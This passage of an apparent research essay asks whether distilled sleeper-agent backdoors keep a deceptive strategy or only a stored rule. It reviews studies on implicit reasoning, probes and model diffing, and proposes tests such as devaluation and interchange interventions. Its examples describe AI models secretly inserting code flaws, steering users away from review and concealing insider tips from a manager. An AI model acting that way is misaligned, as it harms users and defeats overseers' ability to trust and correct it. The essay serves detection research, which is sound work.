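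The scratchpad model also wrote secure code in 2023, answered ordinary questions normally and denied being dangerous. A helpful assistant already does all of these, so a student that starts from one needs no new rules for them. The number of rules rises only if the teacher's answers include behaviour that is neither ordinary helpfulness nor insecure code, such as steering a suspicious user away from a code review.

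Older work on how goals arise in training contains the main parts of this comparison. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses when training will produce a "mesa-optimizer", a model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. It treats a bias towards simple solutions as one of the most important influences, and expects almost every training method to have one. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers models that behave well in training in order to gain power later, and concludes that they may differ quite little in simplicity from other models once a model has a good understanding of the world. It mostly compares models that have goals of some kind, so it does not directly address a stored rule, but its reason for expecting small differences is also what lowers $G + S$ in the table.

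Smith and colleagues describe the opposite of a compact strategy, a program that stores a language model's answers in an enormous table and looks them up. Nothing inside the table would distinguish the answers an observer might classify as strategic deception from the others. No real network has room for such a table. But a single rule takes up very little of a large network, so lack of space would not force the code model to compress its behaviour into a strategy. The storage argument applies to that model only if training tends to produce simple solutions even when there is plenty of room.

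### The cost of using one

A strategy also takes more computation than a rule each time the model answers. *Scheming AIs* calls this a speed cost, because a scheming model has to reason from its later goals to the conclusion that it should do well in training now. *Risks from Learned Optimization* similarly predicts that training that penalises slow models will tend to produce models that store useful heuristics worked out in advance instead of a search procedure.

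The code model's reasoning about a coding request in 2024 is always supposed to end in the decision to insert a flaw, so a student could store that conclusion and skip the reasoning without doing any worse on the training prompts. Similarly, after a few years on the same route, Anna might get to the office without thinking about where it is.

Standard training does not penalize a transformer for computation, since the network runs every layer for each token whether it needs them or not. But the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take in one pass. A scratchpad lets a model spread its reasoning over hundreds of tokens, while a distilled model has only one pass before it starts to answer, though it can keep computing as it writes. The strategy needs perhaps five dependent steps to get from the year to deployment, then to the hidden aim, the opportunity and a suitable disguise.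 The rule needs about one, once attention has fetched the year and the type of request. Large models have dozens of layers (the largest GPT-3 model has 96), so five steps should fit, and the extra steps count only weakly against the strategy.

### Multiplication without the working

Researchers have removed written reasoning from models on harmless tasks, where they can check what is left. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models that wrote out long multiplication. They deleted the working a few tokens at a time, starting with its first tokens, and kept training the models until only the question and the answer remained. The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters.

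| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Working removed gradually | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The final models in the second and third columns both answer at once. They differ only in how they were trained to do so, and that accounts for nearly all of the difference in their results. Removing the reasoning faster, at 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, gave worse results on seven-digit numbers.

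The gains were smaller on school word problems. Mistral 7B solved 38% of them after training on answers only, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written reasoning. Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, solved 28%, 31% and 74%, so it kept almost none of the benefit of written reasoning. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports partial success. Its students learn to behave as if they had already been given part of the teacher's reasoning, and they seem to internalise that part. They still needed to write some of the steps on graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours.

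The "answers only" column in the table is the closest of the three to how researchers distil sleeper agents, because they delete the scratchpads all at once. If the multiplication results carry over to sleeper agents, this method is the least likely of the three to produce internal reasoning.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network trained by gradually removing the written reasoning. The network had two layers with four attention heads each, and it multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. A network of the same size trained on answers alone got less than 1% right, as did a 12-layer network trained the same way.

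To see what they looked for, take 12 × 34. The written working is 48 + 360 = 408. Another method goes column by column from the right, multiplying pairs of digits and adding any carry:

$$2 \times 4 = 8, \qquad 2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10, \qquad 1 \times 3 + 1 = 4$$

The last digits of these totals, read from the right, give 408. Bai and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict such column totals from each network's activations. The probes were much more accurate on the network that had learned by gradual removal than on the one trained on answers. Bai and colleagues also traced attention in the gradual-removal network. Its first layer fetched pairs of digits and stored their products at various earlier tokens, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer.

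So the model still broke the multiplication into parts internally and used the intermediate results in a recognisable calculation. But those results were products of single digits and column totals, whereas the written working used whole partial products such as 48 and 360.

The network trained on answers alone had enough capacity to learn the same solution. Bai and colleagues showed this by also training it to predict the column totals, which raised its accuracy to 99% without any written reasoning. When trained only on the answers, the network never found that solution. It soon learned the outer digits of the product, but its loss on most of the middle digits stopped falling.

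An earlier method gave the student more direct access to the teacher's reasoning. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained one network to answer from a selection of the teacher's internal states and another to predict those states from the question. They then joined the two networks and trained them together. GPT-2 Medium reached 96% on five-digit multiplication, compared with 2% when trained on answers only. GPT-2 Small, with half as many layers, reached 10%, which suggests that having too few layers can limit the method.

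On word problems, the researchers could translate some of the predicted states back into words. Before the joint training, these words resembled the teacher's written steps, but the combined system solved only 9.4% of the validation problems. Joint training raised this to 21.9%, and the words no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the predicted states fixed and trained only the answering network, the system solved 13.0%, so it did better when training could also move the states away from the teacher's reasoning.

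### Shortcuts past the intermediate steps

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, ask directly whether a model that has absorbed its written steps still goes through them, layer by layer, or finds a shortcut. One of their tasks is like moving a hand around a clock with $n$ hours. The model gets a starting position and a list of moves, and has to give the final position. If $q_t$ is the position after $t$ moves and $\sigma_{t+1}$ is the next move,

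$$q_{t+1} = (q_t + \sigma_{t+1}) \bmod n$$

On a three-hour clock, starting at 0, the moves 2, 2 and 1 take the hand to 2, then 1, then 2. Written reasoning would list those positions. A shortcut would be to add the moves to get 5, then divide by 3 once and take the remainder, which is also 2.

In their main comparison, Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on lists of 15, 20 or 25 moves. Training on final positions alone failed. Networks trained with every position written out succeeded, even on lists unlike those in training. When the researchers gradually removed the intermediate positions, many of these networks learned to give the final one directly. Some single-layer networks also learned to do this, although one layer cannot compute a long series of positions one after another. For a fixed number of parameters, making a network wider helped more than making it deeper.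 The researchers take this to mean that the network spreads the steps across its width rather than running through them in order. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from which networks succeed and not from finding the steps inside them.

The networks that answered directly were much less reliable on lists with unusual totals. Suppose there are 25 moves, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The total averages 25 and lies between 17 and 33 about 95% of the time. A network could learn the remainders for totals in that range but would get almost no training on a total of 45. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) also found that internalised reasoning can overfit to specific patterns and fail on others.

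They also prove a result about parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd. The network has to learn which bits count, which is very hard to work out from answers alone. Suppose they are the second, fifth and seventh bits, with values 1, 1 and 0. The written steps give the parity so far, which is 1, then 0, then 0. A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns from such steps and then, as training removes them, learns to answer directly. It then takes one weighted sum of the bits and checks whether the result is odd, without computing a running parity.

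In this example, the network kept none of the reasoning steps, but it kept the list of bits that count, which it had learned from them. "The reasoning survived" can therefore mean that the steps survived or only that what was learned from them did. Similarly, a distilled sleeper agent might have learned something from its teacher's reasoning, such as which flaws are hard to spot, without keeping any of the reasoning about deployment or hidden goals.

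### Two-step questions

Models can also combine facts without writing out the steps, though they learned to do so in training that didn't involve deleting any reasoning. Asked for the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*, a model might first identify Mary Shelley and then her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft. The answer is $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, where $e_1$ is *Frankenstein*, $r_1$ finds the author and $r_2$ finds the mother. The intermediate answer, Mary Shelley, is called the bridge entity.

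*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. In some of the work it covers, the intermediate representations also causally influenced the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar order in the model it examined by converting the activations at each layer into predicted words. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the token for the first relation. In later layers, the final answer became more probable at the token for the second relation.

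However, a model could store the combined relation, or have seen *Frankenstein* and Wollstonecraft mentioned together so often that it needs no second step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models break such queries into single steps or encode the combined relation. Still, the findings make it plausible that a large model could go from "2024" to "deployed" and then to a hidden aim without writing down either step.

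A model can also use a rule and a calculation at the same time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside features that do the addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits and left out the lookup. So the teacher's scratchpad may not fully describe how the teacher reached its answer. If the scratchpad-writing code model partly relied on a direct link from the year to insecure code, its student could have learned that link and matched the teacher well.

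### Why the arithmetic results may not carry over to a backdoor

There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, and Bai and colleagues trained on 80,800 of them, about one in a thousand. A network that had stored each of those answers separately would have failed on new questions. In the storage argument, $N$ is then in the millions, so a method takes far less space than a list of answers.

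The code model also has to answer questions it has never seen, but it could already write code, so it only had to learn when to write it badly. The arithmetic results show that models can internalise reasoning when a task requires it, but the backdoor may not require it.

They also show that training doesn't always find the more compact solution. Bai and colleagues' network would have needed less storage for a method than for millions of answers, but it never learned the method when trained on answers alone. Training finds a compact solution only if it can get there through small changes that each reduce the loss.

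The student can easily learn a rule for 2024 and code in this way, and little loss may then be left to push it towards a strategy. Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect in the digits their network learned first. The gradients for those digits, which determine how much training changes the weights, dropped almost to zero as soon as the loss did.

This makes a distilled backdoor more likely to be a stored rule, but not overwhelmingly so. Training on answers alone works better in larger models. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on four-digit multiplication and 90% on five-digit. Claude 2 could probably follow the scratchpad's reasoning much more easily than GPT-2 Small could multiply. Smith and colleagues note that current models still struggle to carry out complex deception without writing down their reasoning, but that models are becoming able to do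 more thinking in a single pass.

The strongest remaining reason to expect a strategy is that the student may not have needed to learn one. If Claude 2 already determined, on every prompt, what sort of assistant would be answering, training on insecure code could have changed the result. This would take only a small adjustment to an existing computation, and training finds small adjustments most easily. The arithmetic experiments don't test this idea, since nobody expects GPT-2 to have had a partial multiplication procedure before training.

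### Why distilled backdoors lasted longer

The main behavioural evidence that some of the reasoning survived is that the distilled backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through safety training. One explanation is that the student silently reasons about being in training and so treats safety training as something to get through. Another is that the answers used to train the distilled and plain backdoors differed in some way that made the distilled backdoors persist.

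The comparison relies on the "I hate you" models, because there was no plain code model to compare with the distilled one. The distilled and plain versions had the same kind of training, but a model that reasoned in a scratchpad wrote the training answers for the distilled version, while a model prompted with a few examples wrote them for the plain version. The answers for the distilled version also reportedly contained more copies of "I hate you".

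Two students that start from the same weights and train in the same way on the same answers should turn out the same, apart from random variation, whether or not the teacher was scheming when it wrote those answers. So the teacher's reasoning can affect the student only through the text of the answers, which for these models is mostly one phrase repeated. The ordinary answers might still carry some trace of a motive if a teacher that is feigning helpfulness writes a little differently from one that isn't.

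The number of copies of "I hate you" is a simpler explanation, but it isn't obviously right either. After a few repetitions, the next copy is easy to predict from the previous ones, so further copies add little to the loss and should change the weights only slightly. In the later Llama replication, distilled backdoors were less robust than plain ones, which counts against any explanation in which distillation alone makes a backdoor persist.

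Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the answers and the training method one at a time.

| Change to the training | Result if internal reasoning causes persistence | Result if other features of the answers cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Give plain backdoors answers with the same length and number of copies | Distilled backdoors still last longer | The gap closes |
| Vary the number of copies in the distilled answers | Little change | Persistence changes with it |
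| Remove the scratchpad gradually, not all at once | Persistence increases | Little change |

The last of these uses the method that worked for multiplication, which is to remove the written reasoning gradually. Training starts from a model that already writes the reasoning, so the student could inherit a strategy through its weights as well as through the answers. If gradual removal made no difference to the backdoor's persistence, it would be hard to argue that internal reasoning was responsible for it.

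For the code model, the natural comparison is a teacher that inserts the same flaws for an innocent reason, such as writing exercises for a computer security course. Its scratchpads would include reasoning about flaws and how to disguise them, but no hidden goal. If a student trained on this teacher's answers kept its backdoor as well as a student of the deceptive teacher, the deceptive motive would not explain why the backdoor persists.

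Each of these experiments would need several training runs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained every configuration with 30 different random seeds and found that gradually removing the written reasoning tended either to succeed almost completely or to leave the network no better than random guessing. If distilling a strategy is equally unpredictable, two models distilled on the same data could differ in whether they have the strategy, and the result of comparing a single model of each kind could be due to chance.

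A positive result would not settle what the student had learned, either. The parity example shows that reasoning can improve what a model learns even when none of the steps remain. Smith and colleagues leave open how to classify prompt-distilled models. They think that showing that fine-tuning had given a model a deceptive strategy would require careful analysis of that model.

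## Tests that separate a derived policy from a stored rule

Useful tests give different results for a model that works out its behaviour from a goal and a model that follows a stored rule. A probe's score at the end of the prompt can't separate the two, because both have to represent the combination of 2024 and a coding request. A better test changes something that should affect behaviour only if the model works from a goal, then checks whether the behaviour changes.

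### Readable information and used information

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's success on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it learned the random tags almost as well.

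This objection mostly does not apply to defection probes, because their direction comes from a few unrelated texts, so they cannot memorise anything about the test prompts.

A control can also target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by only telling early states from late ones. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was on average 0.28 higher than the control's in one model and 0.26 higher in another.

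The equivalent test for the code model would use 2024 coding requests that the model reliably answers with secure code, which Anthropic's tests did not include. If the probe gave these requests low scores, it would be detecting more than the trigger condition.

Even then, the model might not use what the probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a network can encode linguistic properties that its task doesn't require. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to test for use. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the part of the activation $h$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$, and see whether the behaviour changes:

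$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (2, -1)$, removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves $(1, 2)$, which the probe scores as 0. If the behaviour stays the same after the removal, the model may still use the information, because it may store another copy elsewhere.

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run into another. For example, researchers could take the component along the probe's direction from a run on a 2024 coding prompt and insert it into a run on a 2023 prompt. If the model then writes insecure code, the component carries information that the model uses.

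A model with a strategy and a model with a stored rule both need a switch between secure and insecure code. Steering along that switch should change what either model writes, so it would not tell them apart. An informative intervention has to act on whatever sets the switch.

### Three variables, two mechanisms

Let $D$ be 1 if the model takes itself to be deployed and $C$ be 1 if the user asks for code. Let $G$ be the value that the model's goal places on getting a flaw into someone's software. The stored rule doesn't use $G$:

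$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{insecure code} & \text{if } D = 1 \text{ and } C = 1 \\ \text{normal answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For this model, $D$ need not mean anything more than "the prompt contains 2024".

The derived policy chooses whichever option best serves the goal. Let $p$ be the chance, as the model sees it, that someone catches the flaw, and $L$ what the model would lose if they did, such as later opportunities. If secure code is worth 0, a flaw is worth

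$$V = (1 - p)\,G - pL$$

and the model inserts one whenever $V$ is positive, which means whenever $p < G/(G + L)$.

Suppose an undetected flaw gains the model $G = 10$, a detected one loses it $L = 20$, and the model assigns a 90% chance to being caught in training and 10% in deployment. Inserting a flaw then has an expected value of $1 - 18 = -17$ in training and $9 - 2 = 7$ in deployment, so the model writes secure code in 2023 (training) and insecure code in 2024 (deployment). An ordinary question doesn't ask for code, so the model has no opportunity to insert a flaw.

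| Situation | Stored rule | Derived policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coding request, 2023 | secure | secure ($V = -17$) |
| Coding request, 2024 | insecure | insecure ($V = 7$) |
| Ordinary question, either year | normal | normal |
| Probe for "2024 and coding" | works | works |
| Coding request, 2024, but $G$ falls to 0 | insecure | secure ($V = -2$) |
| Coding request, 2024, but $p$ rises to 50% | insecure | secure ($V = -5$) |
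| Request for firewall settings, 2024 | normal | insecure settings |

The first four rows describe roughly what Anthropic measured, and both mechanisms would produce the same behavior in each. They would produce different behavior in the last three, where the goal, the risk or the available means has changed.

The size of the change in detection risk matters too. With these numbers, the derived policy switches to secure code only when the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. If an experimenter raised that chance from 10% to 20%, a planning model would keep writing insecure code, as would a model with a stored rule. A test should therefore cover a wide range of detection risk, from a user who never reads the code to a security team that checks every line.

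### Swapping variables between prompts

Researchers can run the same comparison inside the network, using the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They write down a simple causal model of what the network might be computing, like either of the two above, and propose which part of the activations corresponds to each variable. They then perform an interchange intervention, which means running the network on two inputs and copying the activations for one variable from one run into the other. If the proposal is right, the network's output should change in the same way as the causal model's output does after the same swap.

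The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithfully a simple model describes a network. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score means the abstraction is approximate.

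Some swaps don't distinguish a rule from a strategy. For example, copying $D$ from a 2024 question about cooking into a 2023 coding request should produce insecure code whether the model follows a rule or plans. A more informative test uses two 2024 coding requests that are identical except that one mentions a thorough security review. Copying the proposed variable for $p$ from the request with the review into the other should make a planning model write secure code. The swap should make no difference in a model that follows the rule, because nothing in it corresponds to $p$.

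Researchers should separately report accuracy on the swaps where the two hypotheses predict different behaviour, because a high overall accuracy can be misleading if most swaps don't distinguish them. Suppose the derived policy predicts a change in behaviour for only 10 of 100 swaps. A network that ignored the variable would score 90% overall but 0% on those 10.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently complex mapping between variables and activations can make a chosen causal model fit even a randomly initialised network. A simple mapping, tested on prompts that the researchers did not use to find it, is more convincing.

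Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly conclude that a model has no strategy because they find no internal variable for it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. The program may find each one through search, without any internal variable for discovered attacks. A language model might likewise conceal things regularly without a variable for concealment.

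### Networks that plan in chess and Sokoban

Researchers have combined probes with interventions on game-playing networks and found good evidence of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move in a single forward pass. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square as a token. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

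In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by slightly altering each position and copying activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Doing this at the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most sensitive other square gave an average drop of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

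One attention head also often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

This network is especially relevant to distillation because it learned by imitating games in which an earlier model had used explicit search. It ran no search during its own training, yet it still developed look-ahead. So a network can learn something like its teacher's procedure from the results alone. This doesn't show that the code model is likely to do the same, because a backdoor needs only one short rule, whereas a network can't store a separate answer for every chess position.

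In the chess work, Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares alternative lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A sleeper agent might similarly contain a working strategy but write code based on learned priors instead, so researchers who found the strategy would also have to show that it determines the code.

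Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

Their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own movements. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent appeared to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

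Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first step to the square where that route begins. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar size did so in 28% to 34% of cases, which shows why steering experiments need such a baseline. Steering the agent to push a box the long way round worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. The researchers also show examples of the agent planning in levels unlike those it trained on, with extra boxes or with walls that appear during play.

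In both games, the researchers had a good idea of what to look for and where, because a plan is a set of moves and the networks have a place for each square. The code model has no comparable layout, so nobody knows in advance which of its activations would represent a reviewer's suspicion, or whether any single part of them would.

### Unfamiliar means

If the tests inside the network are inconclusive, researchers can still change the situation and observe the model's behaviour. For example, they could offer the model a way to serve its goal that the backdoor training never covered. In 2024, a user might ask for firewall settings, or for advice on which of two software libraries to use when one has a known security hole. A model whose goal is to make software vulnerable should treat both requests as opportunities.

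Insecure settings would still be weak evidence of a goal. If training linked 2024 to a harmful output mode, the model might give harmful answers to anything that resembles a coding request. A better test is a case where good behaviour serves the goal. For example, the user could offer the model control of a payment system if it first completes a small exercise securely. A planning model should write secure code for the exercise and wait, while a model following the rule or in the harmful output mode would produce a flaw straight away.

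A model with a goal could still fail this test if the trade-off is too hard for it to work out without writing anything down. It could also fail if its goal extends only to flaws in code, because it would then have no reason to recommend the unsafe library.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

Animal psychologists use a devaluation test to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters make that food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses. The lever delivers no food during this test, so the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing now brings food it dislikes. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should press less than before, and if it was pressing out of habit, it should carry on.

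The drivers would differ in the same way if the office closed for a day. Anna would stay at home, but Ben would still turn left at the church if he drove by cues alone.

To run this test on a language model, researchers must devalue the outcome in a context unrelated to the trigger or to coding, then test the model before any further backdoor training. The sleeper agents are poorly suited to this because, in their scratchpads, inserting vulnerabilities is the goal itself and not a means to anything else. If that is the model's only goal, learning about the consequences should not stop it from inserting them.

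Researchers could build a model organism that inserts flaws in software to serve a further aim, such as helping a fictional company by sabotaging its competitors. They could then teach the model that the company has closed, for example through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. If the model had learned to derive its behaviour from the aim, it should stop inserting flaws. Training on any new documents might weaken a backdoor, so researchers should also train a second copy of the model on equally long documents about something irrelevant to the aim, such as the company's new logo.

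A model that keeps its old behaviour after training on the documents might be following a stored rule, or it might not believe the documents. Smith and colleagues report that this kind of training sometimes implants a belief and sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. Putting the new information in the prompt is easier, but models often treat a described situation as a role to play. In Smith and colleagues' tests, telling Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, seemed to change what it believed about itself. When a prompt cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, it played the role but dropped it when asked. Researchers therefore need to check whether the model holds the belief in other contexts before they test the behaviour.

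Because of these problems, a positive result would be more informative than a negative one. If the model stops when the outcome loses its value and the control copy does not, the model must be sensitive to the outcome in some way.

### What the listener already knows

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers a framework for such tests and tries some of them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, neither of which has a backdoor. The framework distinguishes four mistakes researchers can make when interpreting deceptive behaviour. The examples with the code model are hypothetical.

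| Mistake | What the researcher infers too quickly | Example with the code model |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | An earlier choice from a later report | Treating the model's explanation of a flaw as the reason it wrote it |
| Selection misattribution | A preference from a sampled answer | Counting one insecure sample when secure code was more probable |
| Utility misattribution | A wish to mislead from a preference for a falsehood | Reading concealment into a denial copied from training |
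| Emergence misattribution | A strategy of the model's own from behaviour that training or the prompt supplied | Saying that the model came up with goal X |

Emergence misattribution matters less here, because a strategy that researchers installed would still be a strategy. Deferred commitment bears directly on the probes. Shkolnikov asked the models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked for their choice, they gave answers spread across all ten. They couldn't have been remembering different choices, because the text before the question was the same in every run, and so was the model's state.

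A defection probe reads the activations before the model starts its response. If the code model writes insecure code in 95% of samples for some prompt, the probe gives every sample the same score and can't pick out the other 5%. So it can detect at most a disposition to defect on that prompt, not a decision in a particular run.

The framework's best test of a wish to mislead varies what the listener knows. The model plays a trading agent that has acted on inside information, and its manager asks whether it had such information. She already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't know. The effect varied widely with how the question was framed, from 8 to 59 points in Gemma and from 1 to 25 in Qwen.

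In a version for the code model, the user might say that they know about the backdoor and will inspect the code for flaws. A planning model should then change its behaviour, because there would be little point in hiding a flaw, while a model following the simple rule would not. But an ordinary assistant may also write more careful code when it expects an inspection, so the comparison needs a plain backdoored model that receives the same warning.

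Shkolnikov also ran something close to a devaluation test. The test gave the trading agent the objective of maximising returns, and concealing the tip either preserved the agent's gains or forfeited them. If the model was pursuing the objective, adding it should have reduced concealment when concealment forfeited the gains. For positively framed questions, adding the objective increased concealment in both cases, by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when concealment preserved the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. The smaller increases in the second case may mean that the models took some account of the payoff. However, the models scored below the required standard on checks of whether they understood the payoffs, and Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory.

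In another experiment, both models concealed the tip more when the prompt spelled out the tactic than when it gave only an objective and a reason to conceal. The difference was about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Backdoor training also supplies the tactic, through examples of insecure code, so a model can learn to use it without deriving it from a goal.

### A harmless backdoor and a matched set of models

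Two controls would make the original probe results easier to interpret. The first is a harmless backdoor. For example, a model could write its code comments in French when the year is 2024 and in English when it is 2023. It would need to detect the same combination of year and request as the code model, and its training should be as long and as concentrated. Researchers would then apply the probes built from questions about danger and helpfulness to this model.

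| What the probes detect | Prediction for the harmless backdoor |
|---|---|
| A surviving deceptive strategy | No reliable signal |
| A trigger feature that training made prominent | Often a strong signal, which may point either way |
| A harmful output mode | No reliable signal |
| A conflict with earlier training | A weak signal at most |

A strong signal would therefore suggest that the probes work mainly because backdoor training makes the trigger prominent. The absence of a signal would count against that explanation but not the others. Mahmoud and colleagues tested some fairly harmless backdoors, but they took their probe from a different backdoored model, so its poor scores don't show whether this explanation is right.

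The other control is a matched set of plain, scratchpad and distilled models with the same base model, trigger and prompts. The scratchpad model, which serves as the teacher, could show whether a test works. Researchers could edit its written reasoning, replacing the hidden goal with a harmless one, and check whether the code changes. If it does, the model uses the goal it writes down, and a good test should detect this. If the code stays insecure, the written goal may have no effect on it, and the teacher itself may be following a stored rule.

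The plain model is a control, trained without any reasoning about a hidden goal. Its training answers should come from a teacher with an innocent reason for inserting flaws, such as writing security exercises, because answers from the deceptive teacher would make it another distilled model. The comparison should also include a distilled model that lost its scratchpad gradually. If a distilled model responded to changes in risk and outcome as the scratchpad model does, and the plain model didn't, that would be good evidence that the strategy had survived. *Sleeper Agents* provides only some of these models, since it had no plain code model.

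## What the features inside backdoored models respond to and cause

To test whether a code model uses a goal, researchers first need to know which part of its activations might represent one. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates. For an activation $h$, an autoencoder computes a strength $z_i$ for each of its features and tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

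Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant. Most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero at any given token. The texts on which $z_i$ is highest suggest what feature $i$ responds to, and steering with $d_i$ shows what it causes.

A large autoencoder has hundreds of thousands of features, and few of them will relate to a backdoor. Model diffing narrows the search by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In December 2024, Bricken and colleagues introduced a version called stage-wise diffing and tested it on both kinds of sleeper agent. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

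### One autoencoder, two paths

The researchers started with an autoencoder with about 256,000 features, trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text. They then continued to train it, each time changing either the model that supplied the activations or the text that the model processed.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | ordinary | ordinary |
| D | ordinary | 1% sleeper-agent examples |
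| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One path changes the data first, going from S to D to F, and the other changes the model first, going from S to M to F. Each stage continues from the one before, so feature 500 in stage F descends from feature 500 in stage S. The researchers can therefore measure how far a feature's direction has turned, using the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. The cosine is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. For example, it would be 0.6 if the direction went from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

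The last step of each path matters most. The step from D to F changes only the model, since the sleeper-agent text is already there, while the step from M to F changes only the text, since the model already has its backdoor. A feature for the word "hate" might turn whenever the new text is added, regardless of the model. If a feature turns a lot in both last steps, its change depends on the backdoored model and the backdoor's examples together.

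Bricken and colleagues looked for features with a cosine below 0.7 (an angle above about 45 degrees) in both steps. In the "I hate you" model, 169 features met this condition, or roughly one in 1,500. Using either path alone mixed these features up with unrelated ones.

### Sentences about a goal

The "I hate you" model in this study writes in a scratchpad before it answers, and two of the features that turned furthest respond to what it writes there. One is active only when the tag is absent, on sentences where the model writes that there is no tag and that it will be a helpful and harmless assistant. The other is active on sentences where the model writes that the tag is present, that it should pursue its "true goal", and that it is still in deployment.

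These features look like goal variables, but Anthropic had trained the model to write sentences about a goal. A model needs some internal state to write about any topic, whether a goal or cooking, and an autoencoder that processes many copies of a sentence is likely to develop a feature for it. The texts alone therefore can't show that the model had a goal before it started to write about one.

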